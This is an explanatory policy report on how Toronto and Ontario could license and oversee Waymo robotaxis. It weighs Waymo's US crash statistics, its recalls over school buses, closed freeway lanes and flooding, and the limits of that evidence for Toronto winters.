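The city could treat a missing first name on a receipt as a breach of its rules, and an expected breach is a reason to refuse a licence. It would be silly for a robotaxi company to lose its licence over this. The city might instead read the rules generously, but it would then be licensing a new kind of business under rules that leave out most of what matters about it.

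Amending the by-law would be much better for both sides. Council could replace the driver's duties with duties on the company, such as answering a passenger's emergency call within a set time or helping someone whose wheelchair does not fit in the car. The City cites its powers over business licensing, consumer protection and public safety as the legal basis for a 2019 amendment, and those powers seem broad enough to cover such rules.

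### Could council limit the fleet or require a person aboard?

In December 2024, City staff proposed capping ride-hail licences at the 80,429 then issued, according to blogTO's *Rideshare driver speaks out against Toronto's new cap on Uber and Lyft* (2024). That cap would not have restrained Waymo, because it exempted zero-emission vehicles and limited the number of drivers, whom Waymo does not need. To restrain Waymo, a cap would have to count cars, perhaps only those downtown at rush hour.

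Council could also charge driverless cars more per trip, as McGrath suggests. The 2016 by-law lists its licence fees as "full cost recovery", meaning they pay for the licensing system. A charge meant to discourage empty cars from circling downtown would have a different purpose, and Waymo might challenge it as a tax the city has no power to impose.

A more drastic option is to require a person in every robotaxi. Minneapolis considered this in the fall of 2026. Starting in October 2027, its proposed ordinance would require a human monitor who has a driver's licence and is paid at least the minimum wage, according to MPR News' *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote* (2026). Supporters wanted to protect drivers' jobs and gain time to study the technology.

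The ordinance passed a committee vote 7–4 and went to the full council for a final vote on 1 October. It appeared likely to pass, but supporters would have struggled to find the nine votes needed to override a veto. A spokesperson for Mayor Jacob Frey said he considered it "a back door ban" that would invite the state to take over.

Such a rule would remove most of the labour savings that Waymo's business depends on. Toronto would also be in a weaker legal position than Minneapolis because Ontario already regulates automated vehicles and allows testing with an empty driver's seat. Minnesota's legislature had failed to pass a statewide law.

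### When can the province override the city?

The province can override Toronto's licensing rules without relying on section 228 of the Highway Traffic Act, which does not let a pilot regulation do so. Under section 11 of the City of Toronto Act, 2006, a by-law has no effect to the extent that it conflicts with a provincial regulation, including by frustrating the regulation's purpose.

The ordinary city licence would probably pass this test, because Waymo could hold one and still obey the province. A rule requiring a human monitor would probably fail if cabinet had authorized taxis with nobody at the wheel. A cap on cars is harder to judge, because a modest limit in the busiest streets looks like traffic management but a limit of five cars for the whole city looks like a ban.

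Toronto has more freedom to make rules under the current regulation, which authorizes only testing. A city rule that applied only to paid rides would not interfere with testing, but it might lose its effect when Ontario replaced the regulation.

Ontario could also take over ride-hail regulation. It has announced the Northlander Rideshare Pilot to inform possible province-wide rules, according to a May letter from the Association of Municipalities of Ontario (2026). If those rules replaced city licensing, Toronto would lose its best means of influencing Waymo, regardless of what it had written into Chapter 546.

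### Kerbs, closures and tickets

The city has firmer control over where vehicles stop. In Ontario, a driver may pick up a passenger in a no-parking or no-standing zone but not in a no-stopping zone. Toronto can therefore use no-stopping signs to keep robotaxis from blocking a streetcar stop or bike lane, and it can set aside pick-up areas nearby. Rules that apply equally to Waymo and Uber would be easier to defend than rules aimed at Waymo.

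The Trillium reports that the City of Toronto banned delivery robots from sidewalks in late 2021, after disability advocates warned that they were a hazard. The ban did not cover Magna's vehicles because they travelled on the road.

Kerb signs are hard for both people and software to understand. Magna expected to need detailed maps and human control for the last few metres of a delivery "for the foreseeable future", partly because it had to interpret several overlapping rules. Waymo's cars may do better, but the city could help by publishing its kerb rules in a format software can read.

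The city can also close a street for construction or a parade, and Waymo must obey the closure. A parking ticket can go to the vehicle's owner, but Curtis asked the province to clarify whom police should charge when a fully driverless vehicle is at fault in a traffic incident. Ontario should settle this before the cars operate without drivers, because a police officer at a blocked intersection can't easily work it out.

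### What data would Toronto receive?

During testing, Toronto depends largely on the data Waymo agrees to share. The Ministry does not share companies' annual reports with municipalities. Magna was to give the city only high-level operating statistics, and the city did not want camera footage or anything else containing personal information. The city has acknowledged that its digital policies cannot override provincial law on data that private companies collect.

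A ride licence would give the city data on Waymo's trips. Before issuing one, the city requires a data-sharing agreement and tests whether the company can produce the necessary records. The 2016 by-law requires records of the time of each trip, the intersections nearest its start and end, and how long the passenger waited.

The by-law measures waiting time by how long a driver is logged in, so a driverless fleet might produce no record of the hours its cars spend circling or parked at the kerb without passengers. Those hours are among the most important for the city to track if it wants to manage congestion. Council could fix this by requiring the same records for each car.

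### Waymo at City Hall

Waymo had registered six lobbyists in Canada by November 2025 (Penrose, 2025, *Alphabet-owned Waymo registers six lobbyists to promote self-driving cars*). Tekedra Mawakana, one of its two chief executives, was listed on Toronto's registry, according to Seek Your Sounds. The city registration covers possible by-laws on "operational authorizations, commercial operations, goods delivery operations and ridehail operations" (blogTO, 2025). Waymo evidently expected city rules to matter and was interested in carrying goods as well as people.

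blogTO reported in spring 2026 that Waymo's representatives and the lobbying firm StrategyCorp had been speaking with transportation managers and the mayor's staff since December 2025. The mayor's press secretary said that Waymo had made no specific request and that regulating driverless cars was the province's job.

Mayor Olivia Chow "will not support Waymo if it costs jobs", drives down wages or contributes to precarious work, according to a statement that BNN Bloomberg (2026) published in April. The statement added that Waymo must demonstrate that this will not happen. That seems hard to do, since a robotaxi does work that people are now paid to do. Taken literally, the condition amounts to a refusal. The mayor can't enforce it against provincially approved tests, but it will matter if council votes on Chapter 546.

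Lorinc, in *Waymo aims to get a driverless foot in Toronto's door*, argues that Toronto should wait to see how the cars perform in dense, complicated cities such as London and Tokyo. That would be a sensible reason for the city to put conditions on a ride licence, but the city cannot use it to delay the testing that Ontario has already allowed.

Waymo announced its Toronto plan ten days before the city election of 26 October 2026. McGrath noted that it had not been an issue in the campaign, so Chow's victory is weak evidence of what voters think about robotaxis. Elliott (2026) reported in *Robotaxi and data centre lobbying set the stage for Council's next term* that Waymo appeared in October's lobbying records and that the new council would first meet on 18 November. First meetings normally deal with appointments and other formalities, so work on a robotaxi by-law would more likely begin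 in committee.

McGrath wants the city to start soon because popular technology companies can turn their customers into a political force. Uber did this in Toronto before the city wrote the 2016 by-law. Waymo has no Toronto customers yet, so this is the easiest time for council to decide what to require of driverless ride companies.

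## How strong is the safety evidence Waymo brings from the United States?

Waymo has good evidence that its driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on ordinary streets in five American metropolitan areas. Its evidence on deaths is much weaker, because fatal crashes are so rare that Waymo hasn't driven far enough to measure their rate well. Its cars have also kept entering closed freeway lanes and passing stopped school buses after software updates meant to prevent both. Ontario's Registrar will have to weigh this evidence without a numerical safety threshold or any record of driverless Waymo cars in Canada.

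### How Waymo decides that its cars are ready

Waymo's safety case argues for the "absence of unreasonable risk" rather than trying to prove that its ADS will never crash. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) traces this idea to established car-industry standards such as ISO 26262. The aim is sensible because no driver is free of risk, but somebody has to decide which risks are unreasonable, and Waymo makes that decision first for a new version of the software.

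Francesca Favarò and colleagues at Waymo set out the company's method in 2023. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes it as layered, credible and dynamic. "Layered" means Waymo looks for hazards at several levels of the system and sets acceptance criteria for them. For example, a failed sensor and a misjudged left turn need different tests.

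To make the case credible, Waymo links each claim to an argument and each argument to evidence, then assesses whether all three together are trustworthy. For example, the claim might be that the car yields to cyclists when it turns right, the argument that it detects them early enough to stop, and the evidence track tests. A good reviewer would ask whether any of those tests took place at night in the rain.

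"Dynamic" refers to how the assessment changes over time. Before launch, Waymo can only predict that the risk will be acceptable. Once the cars are on the road, it checks whether they meet the measures it used to approve the launch.

Waymo's recall filings describe part of this process. In May 2026, seven cars drove into freeway roadworks near San Francisco. The company's Field Safety Committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving, and its Safety Board decided on a recall three weeks later, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator. The response was fairly quick, but both bodies are internal to Waymo.

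Outside review is more limited. Waymo has published the acceptance criteria it uses before deployment. Outsiders can criticize these criteria but cannot check whether a particular version met them. Academic journals have reviewed several of Waymo's crash studies, but the reviewers examined statistics about past driving rather than the safety case for the version Waymo would run in Toronto. The Registrar could ask for an independent assessor's report on that version.

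### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured somebody than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 841 crashes. For crashes that caused a serious injury or death, it estimates a 95% reduction. These figures include every such crash involving a Waymo car, regardless of who was at fault.

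Waymo's safety page has more detailed figures for the 220.6 million miles driven to the end of March. The company reports 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.91 for human drivers. That is about 156 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 863. With this many crashes, chance adds little uncertainty. If the human rate is right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%.

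Serious crashes are much rarer. Waymo's percentages imply that it had three, where human drivers would have had about 50, a reduction of 94%. The same calculation gives an interval of roughly 83% to 99% for that reduction, so even the low end is a large improvement. But with so few crashes, each one affects the estimate. One more would lower the reduction to 92%, and Waymo marks a case as "unknown" when it cannot get the police report in time.

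The table gives the main types of injury crash to the end of March 2026.

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 340 | 13 | 96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 139 | 73 | 48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 81 | 6 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 60 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 57 | 11 | 81% |
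| Involving a cyclist | 56 | 9 | 84% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 38 | 6 | 84% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and show the smallest reduction. The most likely explanation is that Waymo can't control how closely other drivers follow its cars. However, the same pattern would appear if Waymo's cars braked more sharply than other drivers expect, and the totals don't distinguish between the two explanations.

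Understanding AI, a news site, examined 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025, and its findings were mostly favourable to the company. The crash it considered most clearly Waymo's fault happened in Austin, when a front wheel came off and a passenger suffered a minor injury. Software did not cause that crash, but Waymo is also responsible for the mechanical condition of its cars.

The 82% figure averages over large differences between cities. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco but only 62% in Los Angeles, mainly because Waymo's estimate of the human injury crash rate varies so much, from 2.03 per million miles in Phoenix to 7.25 in San Francisco. Waymo's own rate varies fairly little, from 0.57 in Phoenix to 0.93 in Atlanta. A regulator elsewhere would learn more by comparing Waymo's own rate with the local human rate than by looking at the average percentage.

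#### Journal papers and insurance claims

The newest journal paper behind these figures is Waymo's own research, by Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025). It covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current total, and divides crashes into 11 types. Waymo summarizes the results as 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 96% fewer at intersections.

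An earlier paper by Kusano and colleagues covered only 7.1 million miles. It found an 80% reduction in injury crashes and a 55% reduction in police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The injury figure has hardly changed since then, while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold. That is reassuring, because a lucky result from a small sample would probably have shrunk by now.

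Waymo also worked with the reinsurance company Swiss Re to compare liability claims, which people make when they think somebody else should pay for a crash. These claims are a closer measure of fault than a count of all crashes. The first study covered 3.8 million miles and a later one covered 25.3 million. In the later study, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with people driving the latest cars, which often brake automatically in an emergency, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

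The insurance claims studies are a useful record of Waymo's earlier driving, but they cover less than a tenth of the distance it has now driven. They also aren't independent of Waymo, although an insurer has its own reasons to get the numbers right.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The result depends as much on the estimated crash rate for human drivers as on Waymo's own crashes. To make that estimate, Waymo starts with state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where it operates. It then counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways.

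Waymo next adjusts the human benchmark for location, because crash rates are usually higher in dense districts. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. If 60% of its miles were downtown, for example, the human crash rate for downtown would count for 60% of the benchmark. Without this adjustment, a company that drove mainly in busy areas would look less safe than it was.

Waymo then raises the human rate of injury crashes to account for those that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates are about 32% of the total. The adjustment is reasonable, but the estimate is national and the true share may vary by city. Without this adjustment, Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to about 73%. The comparison of crashes in which an airbag inflated uses no such adjustment and also shows an 82% reduction.

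### Objections to the comparison

Waymo both supplies and analyzes the data, which is an obvious concern. It can't simply choose which crashes to report, because a federal order requires companies to report any contact that causes damage or injury, and NHTSA can investigate if the reports look inconsistent. Waymo also publishes the identification numbers of the reports it uses, so other researchers can repeat the crash count, but they have to rely on Waymo for the number of miles driven.

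*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids that problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data. If a company's cars are especially good at avoiding crashes at intersections, those crashes should make up a smaller share of its total. The paper covers driverless operation from 2021 to 2024 by all the companies that report to NHTSA. Its results fit Waymo's pattern of large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but they cannot confirm the size of the overall reduction because a crash mix doesn't show crash rates.

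Waymo's count also leaves out crashes in which its car touched nothing, so a cyclist who swerved around a badly stopped Waymo and fell would not appear. Police data for human drivers generally leave out vehicles that made no contact too, so the exclusion is fair for comparison, but both counts miss some of the harm.

A more serious objection is that the average driver is too low a benchmark, and the new UN rules set the higher standard of a competent and careful driver. Waymo replies that it is measuring how its service changes today's roads, and that nobody has good mileage data for sober, attentive drivers alone. That only partly answers the objection, but even a driver with half the average rate of injury crashes would still have nearly three times Waymo's rate.

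The comparison with human drivers doesn't account for some conditions, including time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo's mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. If robotaxis do more than their share of late-night driving, the comparison is slightly biased against Waymo. Both the robotaxi and human data also include hardly any driving in snow.

Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. This is less of a weakness for a taxi service than it sounds, because Waymo would map Toronto before driving there and the benchmark covers similar roads. But the figures are not evidence of how safely the cars drive on freeways, which the benchmark excludes and where Waymo has had some of its worst problems.

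The comparison also pools several years of driving by different versions of the software. A long good record is stronger evidence about how Waymo develops and checks its cars than about the newest release, because one update can introduce a fault into every car in the fleet, as happened with school buses in 2025.

### What can we learn from the number of deaths?

The 450 million driverless kilometres Waymo cites are about 280 million miles. Since 2014, the American death rate has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At those rates, 280 million miles of human driving would result in between 3.1 and 3.9 deaths.

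That number is small enough to vary a lot by luck. For three possible death counts, the table gives the chance that average human drivers would do at least as well as Waymo over the same distance. The last column gives the highest true death rate for Waymo that would still be plausible at the 95% confidence level.

| Deaths in 280 million miles | Chance that average human drivers would have this many or fewer | Highest plausible rate for Waymo, per 100 million miles |
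|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2–5% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 10–19% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 45–63% | 2.8 |

No deaths would be just about enough evidence to conclude that Waymo's cars were less deadly than average human drivers. One death would be encouraging but could easily be luck. Three deaths would be an ordinary result for human drivers, and Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from much lower than theirs to about twice as high.

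The actual record includes at least three deaths:

- In San Francisco on 19 January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light. The crash killed one person, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents.
- In Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another vehicle then struck the motorcyclist and drove away, according to Boing Boing (2025). The crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* gives a matching account.
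- In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo, which had slowed to about 5 mph. He struck its left rear side and later died, as Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports.

None of these accounts blames the Waymo car, but the deaths should still count, because the human death rate includes every death, whoever caused it. Recording zero deaths and using the first row of the table would be fair only if deaths in crashes where the human driver was blameless were also removed from the human rate. If that halved the number of deaths expected with human drivers, the chance of seeing none would rise to between 14% and 21%, which is too high to rule out luck.

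But counting all three deaths makes Waymo look worse against the national rate, which counts each death once, even if the crash involved five vehicles. If every driver in the San Francisco crash kept a record like Waymo's, the same death would appear in every record. The national rate also includes rural roads, freeways, trucks and motorcycles, so it is only a rough guide to passenger cars on city streets.

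The deaths therefore give little reason to think that Waymo's cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers. Serious crashes are a better guide for now because human drivers have many more of them than fatal crashes. (Waymo's three serious crashes to March probably include the fatal ones in San Francisco and Tempe.) Deaths will become more informative as the fleet grows. Over a billion miles, average human drivers would cause between 11 and 14 deaths, with a less than 1% chance of three or fewer.

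### Failures that the crash rates miss

Many of the failures that worry American regulators injured nobody and therefore hardly affect the figures above. A car can pass a stopped school bus many times before a child steps out in front of it, so regulators have to judge such behaviour by the risk it creates.

#### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after one of its cars stopped for a bus and then drove around it, close to students getting off, according to NHTSA (2025).

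The cause was a feature that helps Waymo's cars keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the automated driving system predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly calculated that they were blocking it and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, according to its filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It updated every affected car by 17 November and recalled 3,067 of them in December.

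The update did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus that morning.

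This incident is particularly relevant to Ontario's requirement for oversight of driverless cars. The software detected that it needed help, the connection worked and a trained person was available, but that person gave the wrong answer. Waymo could guard against such mistakes by programming its cars never to pass a bus when their sensors detect an extended stop arm.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the 2025 fix had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car started moving while a student was crossing.

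Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which may mean that later changes worked. But schools were closed for part of that period, and only violations that somebody catches lead to citations, so the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus would be more convincing.

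#### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway problem followed a similar course. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned roadworks. In May, seven more drove between traffic cones near San Francisco. NHTSA's report on the first recall attributes the problem to software that sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

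Waymo recalled 3,871 cars. It improved their detection of roadworks, made them slow down when they might be in a construction zone, and expanded what remote assistance could do if a car drove into one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June, four days before the last car received the update.

Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. A Waymo also tried to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic on a freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways across the United States.

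Waymo's second freeway recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole American fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and was still working on a permanent fix in late November. Until then, keeping the cars off freeways is an effective precaution. Ontario could easily require the same, since Waymo needs separate approval to test on provincial highways.

After two failed fixes, the Registrar has good reason not to treat a completed software update as proof that a problem is solved. It would be better to ask how often the cars have faced the same situation since the update and what they did each time.

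#### A child near a school

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026).

Waymo calculates that a fully attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, faster than its car did, according to TechYes' *Waymo robotaxi hits child school santa monica nhtsa* (2026). This may well be true if the comparison starts when the child appeared, but a careful driver might have slowed down well before seeing anybody in the road. NHTSA is asking whether the car was cautious enough in the seconds before the child appeared, on a street with a crossing guard, double-parked cars and other children. The National Transportation Safety Board is also investigating.

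#### Floods, police officers and emergency crews

Waymo recalled its cars in May 2026 because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps while it developed a permanent remedy.

In November 2026, Waymo issued another recall over how its cars respond to police officers and emergency workers directing traffic by hand. In one case, a Waymo was following an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

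It is harder to establish how often Waymo's cars get in the way of fire engines and ambulances, because crash rates leave out incidents without a collision. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes several traffic blockages and poor handling of emergencies. The entry's summary is machine-generated, so it is weak evidence about the details.

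Waymo's June freeway update improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles around roadworks, and its November update covered hand signals. Neither update would necessarily help a fire crew whose route is blocked by a car waiting for remote assistance. Toronto's emergency services could ask Waymo how many times this has happened in each American city and how long the crews waited.

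## Does that evidence apply to Toronto's winters, streetcars and traffic?

Waymo's American record is fairly good evidence of how its cars would drive in Toronto in dry summer weather, but much weaker evidence for winter. About 97% of the driverless distance in that record was driven in four metropolitan areas where it rarely snows. Waymo first offered driverless rides to the public in a snowy city in September 2026, in Denver, so it has no results yet from a full winter of that service.

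A crash rate is an average over the conditions the cars drove in, so it can hide poor driving in a rare condition. Suppose an automated car has 0.7 injury crashes per million miles on clear roads and 7 on snow. If a thousandth of its driving is on snow, its overall rate is 0.71, almost the same as its rate on clear roads. In a city where a tenth of its driving is on snow, its overall rate would be 1.33, nearly twice as high.

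### How different is Toronto?

The table compares Toronto with the five areas in Waymo's crash data. The distances come from Waymo, and the weather figures are rounded long-term averages.

| Area | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Snow in an average year | Average January temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | Practically none | 14 °C |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | Practically none | 11 °C |
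| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | Practically none | 14 °C |
| Austin | 21.1 million | About 1 cm | 11 °C |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | About 5 cm | 7 °C |
| Toronto | None | About 115 cm | −4 °C |

The streets differ too. Waymo's cars drove a third of the distance in Phoenix, where many main roads are wide, straight and about a mile apart. San Francisco is a better match for downtown Toronto because it has dense traffic, many cyclists and rail vehicles running in the street.

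Waymo's injury crash rate varies fairly little among these five areas despite their very different streets, which is a good reason to expect the evidence to carry over. But an independent study suggests that Waymo can perform poorly at first in a new city. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Overall, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but its rate in Austin was higher than theirs, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

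Waymo only opened to the public in Austin in 2025, so the Austin sample was probably small and the result may be partly chance. Waymo's more recent figures show 79% fewer injury crashes in Austin than human drivers would have had. The two results cover different kinds of crash, but they are consistent with a poor start followed by improvement.

Steven Waslander, who directs the Toronto Robotics and AI Laboratory at the University of Toronto, expects a "learning period" in every new city while the cars adapt to local driving habits, signs and roads. He considers Waymo's record in its existing cities "significantly better than human driving". He still wants extensive local testing before a driverless fleet starts operating in Canada, partly because of the school-bus failures in Austin, according to The Safety Mag's *Autonomous vehicles could be coming to Canadian roads*.

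### What winter does to an automated car

Waslander also leads WinTOR, a university research programme on automated driving in snow, ice and severe weather. In a February 2025 interview with Changing Lanes, *Automated Driving in Winter Conditions*, he described five problems: the surroundings look different, the sensors work less well, other people behave unusually, decisions become more complicated, and the tires lose grip. A car might face all five at once, for example when somebody is pushing another car out of a snowbank on an unploughed street.

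The table lists the main effects that Waslander and Frances Zhu of the Colorado School of Mines describe, alongside the measures Waymo says it has built into its sixth-generation system.

| Part of the driving task | Effect of snow, slush or ice | Waymo's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Snow in the air hides detail, and slush or ice can cover the lens | Heating and automatic cleaning, with lidar and radar as backup |
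| Lidar | Snowflakes scatter the laser pulses, which adds false points and removes real ones | Redesigned lighting and processing to penetrate bad weather |
| Radar | Little effect, but the picture is too coarse to use alone | New software for tracking objects in rain and snow |
| Finding the lane | Snow hides markings, kerbs and signs | Maps, and cues from how other road users are driving |
| Braking and steering | The tires grip less, and by an uncertain amount | Software that distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, then adjusts speed and braking |

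Using three kinds of sensor makes sense because snow affects each kind differently. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars on its sixth-generation system, and the company can adapt the sensor-cleaning equipment to colder places. But the software has to learn which sensor to rely on. In one of Waslander's experiments, a system that used cameras and lidar performed better at night when the researchers replaced the dark camera images with completely black ones. The dark images contained a little information, which made the system slower to learn to rely on the lidar.

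Maps help a car work out where it is on a snow-covered road, since buildings and poles still stick out, but they are less helpful for deciding where to drive. After a storm, traffic may follow a single pair of tire tracks down the middle of two marked lanes, and a car that keeps to the mapped lane could end up in a snowbank. Zhu told Westword, in *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?*, that automated vehicles have trouble with inconsistent ploughing and partly covered roads. According to SlashGear's *Waymo's Next Big Test Is Coming*, Phil Koopman, an automated-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, says a system may not interpret partly hidden signs and lane markings correctly unless its developers have trained it on them.

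#### Predicting grip

The braking problem is harder because a car must determine how slippery the road is before it brakes. Ignoring reaction time, a car's stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction between tire and road. Typical values of μ are about 0.7 on dry pavement, 0.2 on packed snow and 0.1 on ice. From 40 km/h, the car would need about 9 metres to stop on dry pavement, 31 on packed snow and 63 on ice. To stop within 9 metres on packed snow, it could travel no faster than about 21 km/h.

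Modern cars are good at recovering from a skid. Waslander said automated systems could not yet predict one, and researchers were trying to use cameras or lidar to judge the road surface about a second ahead. Eight months later, Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) described software that distinguishes snow, slush and ice and slows the car when it detects less traction. That is the right approach, but Waymo gave no figures for how often the software is correct. Zhu describes black ice as "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors".

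Waymo's cars can also send one another warnings about road conditions. These would be useful on a Toronto bridge that freezes before the streets around it, although the first car to cross might not get one.

Waslander estimates that human drivers are roughly 50% to 100% more likely to crash on a bad-weather day. If that applies to injury crashes, then in bad weather Waymo's rate could rise to about eight times its present level and still be no higher than the human rate. There hasn't been enough driverless driving in snow to show whether Waymo would stay within that limit.

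#### Which system is in Toronto?

Waymo's strongest claims about winter concern its sixth-generation system, but the Jaguars it is bringing to Toronto first probably have the fifth. In Denver, it put the fifth-generation system in its Jaguars and the sixth in its Zeekr-built vans, according to The Denver Gazette's *Waymo’s driverless cars will face big test in Denver* (2025). A winter of tests with Jaguars would still give Waymo recordings of Toronto snow that it can use to train the newer system. But those tests would not show whether the newer sensors stay clear on a slushy street, so Waymo would need to test those sensors separately in Toronto.

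### Where has Waymo driven in snow?

Waymo began testing in cold weather in 2012, according to Waymo (2017). By October 2025, the company had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snowy conditions, including in upstate New York, the Sierra Nevada and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. It also tests in simulation and on closed courses, where it can deliberately make a car lose traction on ice.

That is enough driving to find many problems but far too little to measure a crash rate. At the rate in Waymo's benchmark, average human drivers would have about 0.4 injury crashes in 100,000 miles, so having no injury crashes over that distance would be unremarkable. In July 2025, Waymo's director of product management, David Margines, told Boston officials that the company had "not yet validated" its system for driverless operation in snow.

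Waymo's cars reached Denver in September 2025. Westword reported that the winter that followed was the city's hottest and driest in nearly a century, so the cars probably had less snow to drive in than a typical winter would have brought. Waymo responded that what one car learns benefits the whole fleet, and it released videos of its cars in snow in Denver, Detroit, Houston, New York, Philadelphia and Washington. The Philadelphia clip shows a freshly ploughed street with a light dusting of snow, and the cars in that city still had a person at the wheel, according to PhillyVoice. Other clips show harder conditions. The videos are evidence that the cars can drive in snow, but Waymo chose them, and they don't show how often a person had to take over.

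Denver is now the most useful comparison. By August 2026, Waymo had been driving its employees around the city for more than a month, and many cars had nobody inside, according to Chuang's *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (2026). Waymo opened the service to the public the next month (*Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, Waymo, 2026). Denver averages about 56 inches (142 cm) of snow a year, while Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city, gets under five inches, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. Waymo did not say whether the Denver cars would drive in the snow or wait for it to clear.

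Even if Waymo's cars drove well through a Denver winter, that would not prove they could handle Toronto's. Denver gets at least as much snow, but its January afternoons average about 7 °C, while Toronto's are roughly at freezing. Snow therefore tends to melt sooner in Denver than in Toronto, where ploughed snow can narrow a street for weeks.

### Can Waymo simply stop when the weather is bad?

Pausing the service is a reasonable precaution, and Waymo has taken it several times in 2026. In May, it paused rides in Dallas over severe weather and freeway concerns (KERA News, *Waymo pauses robotaxi service in Dallas amid weather, safety concerns*, 2026). In November, it paused service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Later that month, it stopped rides across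 the Bay Area before the next storms arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

Stopping the fleet before a storm lets the cars wait in their depot, rather than risk being scattered across the city with passengers aboard. San Francisco's experience suggests that Waymo can learn to stop earlier, though forecasts will sometimes be wrong.

Toronto has measurable snowfall on about 40 days a year. If Waymo paused service on all of those days, its winter service would be safe but not very useful, and customers would lose it when walking and cycling are hardest. Pausing also wouldn't avoid the snowbanks, which remain after the snow stops. In March 2026, Waymo was still working out where to pick people up around snowbanks and how to schedule charging in freezing weather.

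### Streetcars

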